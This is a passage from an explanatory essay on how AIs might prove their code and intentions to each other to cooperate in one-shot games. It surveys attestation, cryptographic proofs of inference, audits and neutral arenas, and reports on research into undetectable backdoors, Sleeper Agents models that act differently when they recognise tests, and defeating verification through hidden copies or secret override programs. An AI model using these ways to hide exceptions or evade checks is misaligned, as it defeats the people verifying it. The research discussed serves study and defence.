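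A commenter on Dai's post noted that Freeman's procedure is expensive only if every pair of AIs has to repeat it for every game. An AI might instead prove once what program it runs, perhaps with special hardware, and then show the same proof to everyone it meets. If the proof costs 100 and is valid for n games, the cost per game is 100/n, which is below 2 when n is more than 50. This works even if the AI never meets the same partner twice, provided it still runs the program that it proved it was running.

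### Games in which one player can simulate the other

Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer's 2023 paper contains a similar model. Alice has $100,000 in savings and is considering letting a company's AI manage them. If the AI cooperates, she and the company each make $25,000. If it defects, it takes everything. For $7,000, Alice can hire a programmer to simulate the AI and find out what it will do, and the AI can't tell whether she has.

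If Alice can't simulate the AI, she walks away and nobody gains anything. If she can, then in one equilibrium she simulates it five times in six and otherwise trusts it without checking, while the AI defects 7% of the time. Alice gains $16,250 on average and the company $25,000. In another equilibrium, the AI usually defects and Alice walks away without simulating it. Kovařík and colleagues prove that the pattern in the table above is general. A higher simulation cost leaves the simulator's strategy unchanged and alters the other player's in proportion, except at a finite number of costs where the equilibrium changes abruptly.

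They also prove that if simulation reduces the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount, it makes possible an equilibrium that is better for both players whenever the only obstacle is a lack of trust in the player being simulated. The one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't meet this condition. Their simulator always makes its best reply to what it learns, and in the dilemma the best reply to cooperation is defection. Simulating B therefore has no value to A, and B has no reason to cooperate. The illustrative model avoids this only because B can read A's program and see that A won't exploit a cooperator. For checking to support cooperation, the AI that checks must therefore be open to inspection too, or have some other way to commit itself to not exploiting a cooperator.

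In some games, simulation makes both players worse off. In one example, two people could start a business that would earn each 100. One would then protect the profits with a four-letter password. The other could try to guess it but would go to jail if she guessed wrong, so she wouldn't try. If she could easily simulate her partner choosing the password, she would steal the money. Her partner would know this, so they would never start the business. An AI that lets others inspect it to prove that it will cooperate could similarly reveal secrets that make it unsafe to cooperate.

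Simulation can hurt the player who uses it, even when it is free and voluntary. Suppose B has a move that is better for B whatever A does, and that when B makes it and A responds well, A gets 2 and B gets 1. Once A can simulate B, B can act as though it had moved first. It can commit to its other move and rely on A to adapt, which gives A 1 and B 2.

These results assume that the simulator learns exactly what the other player will do, even if its program makes a random choice. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens if the simulator learns only the probabilities. Alice can now lend $100,000 to Bob's robot for an expected profit of $20,000 each if it cooperates, and simulating the robot costs $2,000. Bob could submit a robot that always cooperates, but he would gain by replacing it with one that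 steals the money 1% of the time, because Alice would still make the loan after seeing the odds. He can keep lowering the cooperation rate to about 83%, where Alice expects to break even on the loan. At that rate she can't recover the $2,000, but she has already spent it by the time she decides whether to lend. Alice foresees this and doesn't pay for the simulation, so the only equilibrium is that she makes no loan.

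Partial trust can solve this problem. Suppose Alice can also lend on safer terms, which reduce both the profit and the amount the robot can steal. If the robot's cooperation rate falls below about 88%, she switches to the safer terms, which Bob likes less. Bob therefore usually keeps the rate at that level, where a full loan earns Alice nearly $6,000, more than the simulation costs. An AI could also remove the temptation by visibly refusing to deal with any program that isn't certain to cooperate, but the other side would have to verify that commitment too.

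Two AIs could also share a simulation. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes a device that takes both agents' code and shows them a simulation of their game before they play it. A single simulation doesn't help, because agents who have just watched one know they are in the real game, and they defect. But if the simulated agents also watch a simulation, whose agents watch another, and so on, with some chance at each level that the device stops running simulations, then no agent can tell whether it is real. An agent that defects may be inside a simulation that the real agents are watching, and they will respond by defecting.

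They prove that this is strategically equivalent to an infinitely repeated game. With the standard payoffs, a policy of permanent retaliation sustains cooperation if the chance of another round is at least 1/2, so the device could refuse up to half the time. At that rate it would run only one simulation on average, though each simulation has to be good enough for an AI to mistake it for reality. As in repeated games, cooperation is only one of many equilibria. For example, one agent could insist on defecting against a cooperator whenever the number of simulations is divisible by 10.

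The simulated party can also affect the cost of simulation. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues note that Bob might make his robot easy to understand, or pay part of Alice's costs, if he wants her trust. If he means to cheat her, he might obscure the robot's design. They doubt that he could reduce the cost to zero, because Alice would always be tempted to save effort by checking less thoroughly. A more basic problem, which the 2023 paper acknowledges, is that the other party might supply fake code or change the code after sharing it.

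### Cooperating on the basis of a similarity score

An AI might not need to read or simulate the other's program if it could learn how similar the two programs are. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2022) studies a game in which each player submits a policy, and each policy receives only a number measuring how differently the two make the decision at hand. A mediator might supply the number, or the agents might be able to see that their policies came from the same code base.

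In the main example, the payoff for defecting against a cooperator is 4 instead of 5. Each policy receives a number equal to the difference between the two players' thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, and it cooperates if that number is no higher than its own threshold. If both thresholds are 1, the number never exceeds 1 and both policies always cooperate. If one player lowers her threshold to 0.75, the difference rises to 0.25. Her policy then cooperates only half the time, but the other policy also cooperates less, three-quarters of the time. Her payoff falls from 3 to 2.75, so she has no reason to make the change.

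But the result depends on the payoffs. With the standard payoff of 5 for exploiting a cooperator, the same change would raise her payoff from 3 to 3.125, and full cooperation would no longer be an equilibrium. A different measure of similarity could restore it. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem like Tennenholtz's, which says that for any outcome that gives each player at least their minimum payoff, some measure makes that outcome an equilibrium. But the measure in their proof returns 0 when two particular policies meet and 1 otherwise, which is close to CliqueBot's test for an exact copy. So the theorem shows that a single number can give players enough information to cooperate, but not that an ordinary measure of similarity will.

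Similarity may also make it easier to agree on terms. When players can fully read each other's code, there are many equilibria in which one player gets more than the other. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under certain conditions, including that nothing looks more similar to a policy than its own copy, the best equilibrium gives both players the same payoff. The proof covers symmetric games in which each move adds a fixed amount to each player's payoff. That includes their version of the dilemma but not the one with standard payoffs, where defecting gains 2 against a cooperator and only 1 against a defector.

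They also tested whether neural networks could learn to cooperate in this way, using a more complicated dilemma in which full cooperation was worth −1 to each player and mutual defection −5. When two networks started from random settings and took turns learning the best response to each other, they generally ended up defecting in all 26 runs. In another 28 runs, they first trained each network to do well against both its own copy and randomly generated opponents. In 26 of these, the networks reached a partly cooperative equilibrium, and the average payoff across the runs was about −2.77. So learning can find these equilibria, but here it needed a training method designed to produce them, and the networks lost some of their initial cooperation as they learned from each other.

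A similarity score can influence a CDT player here because she chooses her policy before anyone measures it, so lowering her threshold changes the score. If a CDT agent instead receives a fixed score before choosing, its choice can't change the score, and it defects even if the score is 100%.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) studies this second situation. To describe the behavior of many language models in its experiments, the paper treats similarity as the probability b that if one player changes its strategy, the other makes the same change. In the paper's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, full cooperation is the only symmetric equilibrium when b is above 1/2. With the standard payoffs, full cooperation is an equilibrium under this definition only if b is at least 2/3, because a player who starts to defect occasionally gains 2 each time it defects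 but loses 3 each time the other does. Tit-for-tat and the ε-grounded FairBot have a limit of 2/3 for the same reason.

Researchers gave nine language models similarity scores from 0% to 100% and had them play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Six models always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score, often on the grounds that it had no control over the other player. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% and never at 100%. The researchers collected only ten responses for each condition, but the differences between models are too large to be due to chance. An AI that sees a high score therefore can't predict what the other will do unless it also knows how the other interprets the score.

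The kind of test behind the score made very little difference. Kundu and colleagues told five of the models that the score came from one of several tests, ranging from moral dilemmas to coin tosses. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B recognized that agreement on coin tosses or die rolls is no evidence of how another player will choose, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%.

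Some of the scores were also misleading. When the researchers computed similarity from how often the models agreed on very hard exam questions, the scores were low and nearly all the models defected. When the models instead judged how similar they were from their answers and explanations on the same questions, they gave high scores and achieved about 62% of the possible gain from cooperating.

An AI can read a score with little effort, but somebody has to compute the score honestly and from evidence relevant to the game. Otherwise f is high, because if a model will cooperate based on a score from coin tosses, anyone who can send it a high score can then defect against it.

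## How an AI could prove what it is running and what it will do

A model of verification can sum up a check in two numbers, its cost and how often it fails. A real check has to establish several different things. If A wants B to rely on its cooperation in a one-shot game, A may have to support five separate claims:

1. This is the code. B has read the complete program, and A can't later pass off a different one as the same.
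2. This code is running. One of A's machines is executing the program, not just storing it.
3. Nothing else can override its move. No other program, machine or person on A's side can make a different move in its place.
4. A will not replace it before the move.
5. It will cooperate.

An AI can make some of these true and still cheat. For example, A could run exactly the program B has read but let a second program control the equipment that makes the move. Even if A is completely honest about what it runs, B might be unable to work out what the program will choose.

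### Rebuilding an AI under joint observation

In 2008, Dai asked an online mailing list how superintelligent AIs could prove their source code to each other. Freeman's answer, which Dai quoted the following year, has three steps:

1. A shows B the source code it wants to prove it runs.
2. A and B build a new agent by a manufacturing process that both monitor, closely enough for both to know that the new agent runs that code.
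3. A shuts down and gives the new agent all its resources.

B never finds out what A was running before, and doesn't need to, because the new agent makes the move. A may have had a secret exception for one-shot games until it shut down, but that doesn't affect what the new agent does. A needn't object to shutting down. A paperclip maximizer cares about paperclips and not about its own survival, so it will accept the replacement if the new agent also wants paperclips and can get more of them by cooperating.

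Watching the construction gives B direct evidence of what code the new agent is running. A's handover of everything it owns is meant to leave it with no means to override or replace the new agent. This is the weakest part of the method, because B can't easily confirm that A has handed over everything. A hidden copy of A with a small factory might take back control before the new agent makes its move.

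A chip from A's own factory might contain circuits that do something that isn't in the source code, so B would also have to monitor how the chips are made, and perhaps the machines that make them.

Who goes first matters less, because A can give its new agent code that cooperates only with an agent B has rebuilt in the same way. B then can't exploit A's new agent by delaying, but it can read that agent's code and learn its plans and weaknesses.

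Freeman's method leaves two agents with different goals, whereas a joint successor acts for both. The method also doesn't show what the new agent will do, unless B can work that out from the code.

### Remote attestation

The commenter on Dai's post who suggested an easier proof using special hardware meant remote attestation. In this method, a trusted chip signs a statement about which software it has loaded. Hal Finney, a cryptographer who had already built an online system using this technology, said in the discussion that it interested him partly as a prototype for the issues that would arise once minds could prove things about their source code to one another.

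Attestation usually works like this:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret signing key and publishes what others need to check its signatures.
2. When A's machine loads a program into protected memory, the chip computes a hash, which is a short fingerprint of what it loaded.
3. B sends A a new random number, so that A can't reuse an old statement.
4. The chip signs the hash together with B's number. B checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the code it has read.

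This now works on the chips that run large AI models. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) tests a setup in which an Intel processor and the NVIDIA graphics chips (GPUs) attached to it each produce a signed report. The hardware also encrypts the program's memory and the traffic between chips, so whoever operates the machine can't read or alter the model while it runs. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that NVIDIA's earlier H100 doesn't encrypt its own memory or the direct links between GPUs, but that its successor encrypts both.

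The protection takes little extra computing power. Asad and Grunseid, who both work for Confidential.ai, a company in this field, found that a well-configured system running a language model lost about 1% to 3% of its speed. Standard software lost 30% to 40% in some configurations, mostly for avoidable reasons. Training on eight GPUs slowed by 10% to 13%. The largest model they tested had 397 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine what a neural network does. They did not measure the security of the hardware or the time that attestation takes. *EnclaveX* (2026) found that its own attestation software added no noticeable delay for a model with 8 billion parameters, beyond the delay from the protected machine it ran on.

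Attestation is good evidence of which code is running, provided the hash covers the model's parameters as well as the software around them. It is weaker evidence that nothing else can override the move, because A may own other machines. B can reduce this risk by accepting only moves signed with a key that the attested program created and never released. This works if the move is a message, such as an order to transfer money, but not if it is a physical act that any of A's machines could do, such as seizing the substance in Yudkowsky's example.

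The signature also describes only what the chip loaded at launch. A could shut the program down a minute later and start another, so B needs a new statement as close to the move as possible.

B also has to trust the manufacturer, because attestation shifts trust to the chip vendor's keys and firmware and to the chip's resistance to leaks (Song, 2026, *FlashProve-Next*). Researchers have broken trusted hardware from several manufacturers, and A is especially well placed to do so because it has the chip. AIs from different companies might both trust a manufacturer such as NVIDIA, but this option isn't available to AIs from different planets, which have no manufacturer in common.

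B could check A's machine without a manufacturer's key by timing it. Suppose B writes a program tailored to A's chip, so that it takes 10 seconds there but would take 20 on a simulation of the chip. If A returns the right answer in about 10 seconds, the program probably ran directly on the chip, and B can use it to check what else the chip loads. But B has to know A's hardware in detail and be sure that A has nothing faster, which would be hard if A were a stranger.

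### Proving that a model produced an output

A can also use cryptography to prove what a model does, without any trusted chip. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes what such a proof must establish: that an output is what a particular model produces from a particular input and a random seed that the model's owner didn't choose. The steps are:

1. A publishes a commitment to the model's parameters, a short string that A can't later match to different parameters.
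2. B supplies the input and helps to determine the random seed.
3. A runs the model and expresses every step of the calculation as equations between whole numbers.
4. A computes a proof that all the equations hold. B can check it without repeating the calculation and, in some systems, without learning the parameters.

These proofs became much faster during 2026. In March, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli et al., 2026) reported that producing a proof typically took at least 1,000 times as much work as the calculation. It cited a system that took about 15 minutes to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters.

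In November, Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that it tested on a model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of which are active for any one token (a word or part of a word). FlashProve handles 1,000 tokens in about nine seconds on average on one GPU, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). An earlier system took 14.3 hours to handle the same number of tokens for the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

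Solberg's own system, Sable, proves 4,096 tokens from a model with 32 billion parameters in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for about 6.4 cents. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports that another system, DeepProve, needed over 21 minutes for 1,024 tokens from a model with only 0.27 billion parameters.

| Method | Model size (parameters) | Reported overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation on protected GPUs | 229 billion | About 1.5% to 3% |
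| FlashProve | 400 billion | 72 to 94 times the GPU time of ordinary use |
| Sable | 32 billion | 41 to 50 times the time of ordinary use |

The figures for the two proof systems come from different hardware and baselines, so they aren't directly comparable. But either kind of proof adds thousands of times more computing than attestation does, so an AI would use a proof mainly when it doesn't trust the hardware or when the stakes are high. A one-shot game needs very few proofs. FlashProve checks one token at a time by default, and one token is enough for a choice between "cooperate" and "defect".

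The proofs apply to a slightly different model from the one people normally use. Ordinary chips round their results in ways that vary with the hardware and the order of the calculation, so both systems replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. Sable's version picks the same next token as the original about 86% of the time. A can avoid this mismatch by agreeing to play whatever the whole-number version chooses, but then B can't rely on what it knows about the original.

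Solberg notes that FlashProve accepts a reply that someone has cut short. If a model wrote "cooperate unless the other side is weaker", its owner could present a valid proof that it wrote "cooperate".

A proof of inference is strong evidence of what the code is and what it does with one particular input, but not that the code controls anything. Song explains that such a proof shows that the owner has a valid record of the calculation, but not which machine ran it. A could prove that its model chose "cooperate" and then defect by other means.

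The two sides could agree that a move counts only if it comes with a valid proof that the agreed program chose it. A bank might, for example, carry out A's transfer only if A provides such a proof. But if cooperating means sending money, A can still defect by sending nothing, and no proof can prevent that. To rule this out, A would have to give up control of the money before the program made its choice.

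Some proofs take less computation because they check only a random sample of the calculation. Anchuri and colleagues' method produces a proof in milliseconds, and *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports sampled proofs for a model with 70 billion parameters, though from a single run. Sampled proofs are less useful for a one-shot game. Song's system, at its default settings, accepts a reply even if the provider has replaced almost half of the tokens. That is reasonable for catching a company that saves money by using a cheaper model, but in this game changing a single token turns cooperation into defection. Anchuri and colleagues recommend their method for cases where the same party answers many queries or is penalized when caught, and neither is true of a one-shot game.

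### Audits of logs and computing capacity

B could instead audit A's records. A logs what its machines compute and commits to the logs, and B picks entries at random and runs them again. Rounding can make the same computation give slightly different results on different machines, so B has to allow for small differences. *TOPLOC* does this with fingerprints of a model's internal calculations that take up only 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. In its tests, it caught every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms. But B needs a copy of the model to make the comparison.

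Random audits work best against someone who cheats often. According to *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an essay on policing agreements about AI, inspectors need to catch only one instance of cheating. If B checks 1% of the entries, it has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one false entry when there are 500, but only a 1% chance when there is one. In a one-shot dilemma, a cheat needs only one false entry, and B could find it only after the game, when it can no longer retaliate.

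The essay also points out that B can't tell from a mismatch alone whether the cause was cheating, a hardware fault or a mistake in the checking software. If B excuses every mismatch, A can cheat and blame a fault, but if B treats every mismatch as cheating, it will sooner or later break off cooperation with an honest partner.

Even if perfect logs show that A ran the agreed program, A could also be running another one in secret. B could try to prevent this by estimating A's total computing capacity and requiring A to use whatever the agreed program doesn't need on puzzles that are hard to solve but easy to check, which would leave no capacity for secret work. But A might own machines that B doesn't know about, or have a faster way to solve the puzzles.

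The method could also let B rule out a second large mind on A's side but miss a one-line program that changes "cooperate" to "defect". Training a large new model in secret takes a lot of computing capacity, but running such a program takes almost none.

### A neutral arena

The two AIs may not need to prove anything about themselves if simpler programs can play for them:

1. A and B set up a machine that both trust, perhaps by building it under joint observation as Freeman suggested.
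2. Each submits a program and places its share of whatever is at stake under the machine's control.
3. The machine gives each program the other's code, runs both and carries out their moves.
4. A and B learn only the result.

B never sees A's own code, so A doesn't have to reveal its secrets. Each side also has a reason to submit a program that is easy to understand, because the other side's program will cooperate only if it can predict its opponent's move. Building one small machine together should take far fewer resources than rebuilding two superintelligent AIs, and they can reuse the machine for other games.

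The arena fails if A and B can ignore the result. A could plan to break the agreement afterwards and still submit a program that cooperates. No inspection of the program would reveal the plan, because the plan isn't in it. The arena therefore has to control the stakes as well as decide the outcome. This is easy enough if the stakes are money in an account. In Yudkowsky's example, the arena would have to hold the disease-curing substance and be able to defend it against both sides.

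A reader of Dai's post proposed a simpler device that shows each player the other's choice, lets both change their minds, and makes the choices final only when neither wants to change. If one player switches to defection, the other sees this and switches too, so nobody can exploit a cooperator. Another reader objected that this replaces the Prisoner's Dilemma with a different game. That is right, and it is true of any arena that controls the stakes. But two AIs that would otherwise get 1 each have no reason to avoid a different game in which they each get 3.

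The table below shows what each method can establish when it works as intended.

| Method | This is the code | It is running | Nothing can override it | A won't replace it | It will cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint reconstruction | Yes | Yes | If A hands over everything | If A hands over everything | No |
| Remote attestation | Yes | Yes, at launch | If the program must sign the move | If B gets a new statement at the time of the move | No |
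| Proof of inference | Yes | No | If the move requires a proof | If the move requires a proof | For the input in the proof |
| Audits | For the entries B checks | Afterwards, for those entries | No | No | No |
| Neutral arena | Yes | Yes | If it controls the stakes | If it controls the stakes | If the program is simple enough |

### Why a network's parameters do not reveal its conduct

The last column is the hardest to fill in if A is a large neural network. Even if B has all of the network's parameters and knows that the network alone will decide, B may not be able to predict the decision.

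Part of the difficulty is that no checker can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will cooperate. If one existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so the checker would be wrong about that program. Alan Turing used an argument of this kind in 1936 to show that no program can decide for every program whether it will ever finish. In 1953, Henry Rice extended the result to almost every question about what programs do.

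This limit is less serious for cooperation than it sounds. No checker can be right about every program, but one can be right about many and return "don't know" for the rest. An AI that wants others to trust it can choose to be a program that the checker can verify.

A neural network also avoids Turing's problem, at least for each token it produces, because it does a fixed amount of calculation and then stops. In principle, B could run it on every possible input, but if the network recognizes 100,000 different tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible inputs of only ten tokens. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that, for a common type of network, deciding whether any input in a given range produces a given kind of output is NP-complete, so no known method, however clever, is fast in every case.

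B only needs to know what the network does with the input it will receive in the game, not with every possible input. If B knows that input exactly, it can run the network on it and see what it decides. But A's side could add something to the input at the last moment that changes the decision.

Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed how well a designer can hide such a trigger in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). In their first method, which works with any model, the designer adds a hidden test for a valid digital signature in the input. If the signature is there, the model does what the designer wants, and otherwise it behaves normally. Someone who can only try out inputs has no realistic chance of triggering the backdoor, because that would require forging a signature, but they might notice the test if they could read the code.

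Their second method works for certain simple kinds of network that start from random numbers. To plant the backdoor, the designer chooses those numbers in a special way and then trains the network normally. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can distinguish the resulting network from one without a backdoor, even with full access to the parameters and the training data.

The theorem by Goldwasser and colleagues shows that B can't assume that access to all the parameters is enough to detect a backdoor. They didn't prove it for the way companies train large language models, so it doesn't show that every large model could hide an undetectable backdoor. B can guard against secret signatures by fixing the exact input, so that nobody on A's side can insert one. But the trigger might instead be something that only the real game contains, such as its date or the size of the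 stakes.

Another approach is to test the model on many situations like the real one. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes how an auditor can do this without seeing the model's parameters. The model's owner commits to the parameters before the auditor chooses the test inputs, so the owner can't adjust the model to suit the tests. The owner then proves how the model scored. In the prototype, proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion.

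If B chose 59 situations at random and the model cooperated in all of them, B could be about 95% confident that it would cooperate in at least 95% of such situations. For one of the smaller models, the proofs might take about an hour. But B can apply the result to the real game only if the model can't distinguish the game from the tests, and there is evidence that models sometimes can. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured how well models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

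A model that can recognize a test may behave differently in one. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained models to do this. The models wrote secure code when the prompt said the year was 2023, but inserted security flaws when it said 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behavior. Training them on examples that provoked the bad behavior sometimes made them better at recognizing the real trigger. An AI could similarly cooperate in tests and defect when it sees signs of a real one-shot game. Committing to its parameters before the test wouldn't expose this.

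B might do better by looking inside the network. Interpretability researchers try to work out how a network produces its outputs by studying its parameters and internal activity. In a follow-up to *Sleeper Agents*, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) found that simple measurements of internal activity could predict almost perfectly when that paper's models were about to misbehave. This is encouraging, but the researchers knew what kind of misbehavior to look for, and nobody had trained the models to hide it from such measurements. A designer who expected B to use these measurements could train an AI to evade them.

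Explaining an arbitrary decision is harder. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced the steps one of the company's models took to reach its answers. They said their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Interpretability can therefore improve B's chances of catching a hidden defector, but it can't yet show that a large model won't make an exception for this game.

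### Why a small program is easier to check

A can write a short program for this one game and let it choose the move, rather than using its whole mind. The ε-grounded FairBot has only two instructions, and B can prove in a few lines of algebra how it responds to another copy of itself. A program this short has no vast set of parameters in which A could hide an exception. Attestation and cryptographic proofs also become much easier, since even 50 times the computation needed to run such a program is very little.

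FlashProve's designers divided their own system in a similar way. According to Help Net Security, they used Lean to prove that a small program for checking proofs accepts only statements that their security theorem covers. They didn't do this for the much more complicated software that produces the proofs, and didn't need to, because B can rely on a proof that passes a sound check no matter what produced it. Similarly, A's full mind can decide whether to play and which program to submit, and B has to understand only the program.

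Even then, someone has to confirm that the mathematical statements describe the program actually running. Anthropic warns that its paper, its Lean proofs and its working code may not match exactly, and that people have to check the Lean statements by hand. Two AIs could probably check this match much more thoroughly for a program of a few lines than for a large system.

A short program is less suitable when cooperation is hard to define. In Tennenholtz's example, a program can easily tell whether a programmer has opened her disk space to others. Judging whether A has kept a promise to share a technology fairly or to leave a region of space alone is much harder. A program that could do this might have to be a large model itself, in which case B would again be unable to predict it.

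A also has to show that the short program is in control. That takes something like Freeman's handover, but A can hand over only the resources at stake in this game.

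## How current language models play

Researchers have tested language models on the same kind of choice that Dai's two hypothetical superintelligent AIs would face. Most of these experiments use repeated games, where a model can retaliate, so only a few bear directly on the one-shot dilemma.

### One-shot games with an unidentified partner

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) compared reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, with models that answer directly. They told each model that it and another participant had 100 points each. Option A was to give all 100 to the other participant, who would receive double, and Option B was to keep them. If both give, each ends up with 200, and if both keep, each has 100. A player who keeps while the other gives ends up with 300 and leaves the other with nothing. Li and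 Shirado ran the game 100 times with each model.

| Developer | Answering directly | Cooperation rate | Reasoning first | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 95% | o1 | 16% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96% | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 3% |
| DeepSeek | V3 | 3% | R1 | 0% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 96% |

With 100 runs, chance could shift each rate by up to about 10 percentage points, far too little to explain the drops for OpenAI and Google. But DeepSeek's V3, which is not a reasoning model, nearly always defected, and Claude nearly always cooperated even when it reasoned first. So the developer mattered about as much as reasoning.

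Two models may differ in more than how much they reason, so Li and Shirado also varied the amount of reasoning by a single model, GPT-4o, in a one-shot public goods game. Each of four players keeps 100 points or puts them into a pot that is doubled and split equally. A player who contributes 100 points gets only 50 of them back, so keeping them is the dominant choice, as defecting is in the Prisoner's Dilemma. GPT-4o contributed 96% of the time when it answered at once and 33% of the time when it first wrote out 15 steps of reasoning. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again reduced cooperation by 57.7%.

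Li and Shirado suggest that models give spontaneously because companies train them to reflect people's prosocial values. They attribute the greed to reasoning techniques first developed for games like poker, where one player's gain is another's loss. The second explanation is speculative. A simpler one is that the dominance argument takes only a few steps, so a model that writes out the consequences of each option is likely to find it. The symmetry argument also requires a reason to think that the other player reasons the same way, which the prompt didn't provide.

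The prompt also described future interaction as uncertain, so a model might have cooperated in the hope of another round. It didn't identify the partner as a person or an AI, or instruct the model to maximize its own points. Giving takes 100 points from the model and adds 200 to its partner's total, so a model that values its partner's points more than half as much as its own faces no dilemma.

*Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025) measured how often smaller models cooperated the first time they met a partner in a tournament. Qwen3 cooperated in 26% to 39% of first encounters, depending on the tournament's structure, and Phi4 in at most 43%. Cogito reached 71%. The paper calls these one-shot interactions, but the models kept playing afterwards, so they could also have cooperated at first to encourage cooperation in later rounds.

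### One-shot games against a copy

*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes an experiment in which Moonshot AI's model Kimi K2.6 was partnered with a copy of itself. RL is reinforcement learning, training that makes a model more likely to give responses that earn high grades.

In one version of the game, two vendors at a one-day fair each post a price card before the gates open. They can hold the standard price or slash it. If both hold, each gets 1 point, and if both slash, each gets 0. If only one slashes, that vendor gets 2 points and the other loses 1. According to the prompt, the other vendor was another instance of Kimi, reading the same sheet.

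In a response from the first step of training, Kimi went back and forth between the arguments of Lewis and Hofstadter. It first worked out that slashing dominates and that its copy would see this too. It then noticed that the copy would follow whatever reasoning it followed, mentioned Hofstadter's superrationality, and chose to hold. It also remarked that many similar puzzles are "designed to elicit this cooperation when the opponent is a copy". It had recognized the game behind the story about market stalls, so its choice may partly reflect a guess about what the questioner wanted.

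Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two copies with the same probability of cooperating may still make different choices. Kimi wrongly assumed that its copy was bound to give the same answer, but its conclusion still holds. Cooperating loses a player 1 point and gives the other 2, so if both cooperate with probability p, each can expect −p + 2p = p points, which is highest when p is 1.

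The researchers then trained Kimi on 32 such prompts. At each step they collected 16 responses to a prompt, graded each by the average number of points it would earn against the other 15, and reinforced those that scored above the group's average. Suppose eight of the 16 cooperate. A cooperator earns −0.07 and a defector earns 1.07, and the group's average is 0.5, so training reinforces defection. Training also reinforces defection in any other mix, even though every response would earn one point if all 16 cooperated. This grading method compares each response with the others held fixed, just as a CDT agent compares its options with B's choice held fixed.

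Training also changed Kimi's opinions. After 70 steps, it was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct decision theory. Before training, it never answered yes when the researchers asked 20 times whether cooperating with a twin is irrational. Afterwards, it answered yes 18 times. But when they asked whether LessWrong, an online forum whose members mostly favor taking one box in Newcomb's Problem, recommends irrational behavior in the game against a twin, Kimi answered no every time, before and after training.

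The researchers caution that they chose a very simple setup to make the effect easy to observe. Companies are unlikely to train models on exact twin dilemmas, and nobody has a good estimate of how large the effect would be in ordinary training. Still, the experiment adds to Dai's worry about designers deliberately building in an exception, because a company could also make its model more inclined to defect just by rewarding it for scoring well against others.

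A fuller test would have one model play against a copy of itself, another company's model and a person, with the same payoffs and wording each time. Kundu and colleagues came close by changing only the similarity score, which moved most of their models from defection to cooperation. GPT-4o's 95% in Li and Shirado's game is harder to interpret because the model had no information about its partner.

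### What models conclude about Newcomb's Problem

Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues built DTBench, a set of questions that tests how models reason about situations like Newcomb's Problem and games against copies of oneself. DTBench has 407 questions with objectively correct answers and 130 about a model's own attitudes, such as whether it recommends taking one box in Newcomb's Problem, according to Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. Random guessing would get 40% of the 407 right.

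The best models now make very few mistakes on the questions with correct answers. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of them correctly. A model can score this well and still defect against its copy, because it may know what a decision theory recommends without following it.

There is some evidence that stronger models lean away from CDT. According to *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, Oesterheld and colleagues found in 2024 that models were more likely to take one box if they did better on the DTBench questions, and also if they did better on two general measures of ability. More recently, the researchers who trained Kimi asked Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 100 times each which decision theory is correct. Both chose functional decision theory, a close relative of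 TDT, every time.

These results fit Yudkowsky's expectation that capable reasoners will converge on something like TDT, but they are weak support for it. The models were trained on texts that include the arguments for such theories and arguments about the people who make them. Of untrained Kimi's pro-CDT answers to a question about LessWrong, just over half contained a hostile remark about the forum, and one blamed the popularity of taking one box there on a cult of personality around Yudkowsky. If a model's answers depend this much on how its training texts describe a community, agreement among models may only show that they learned from the same texts, which AIs from different planets would not share.

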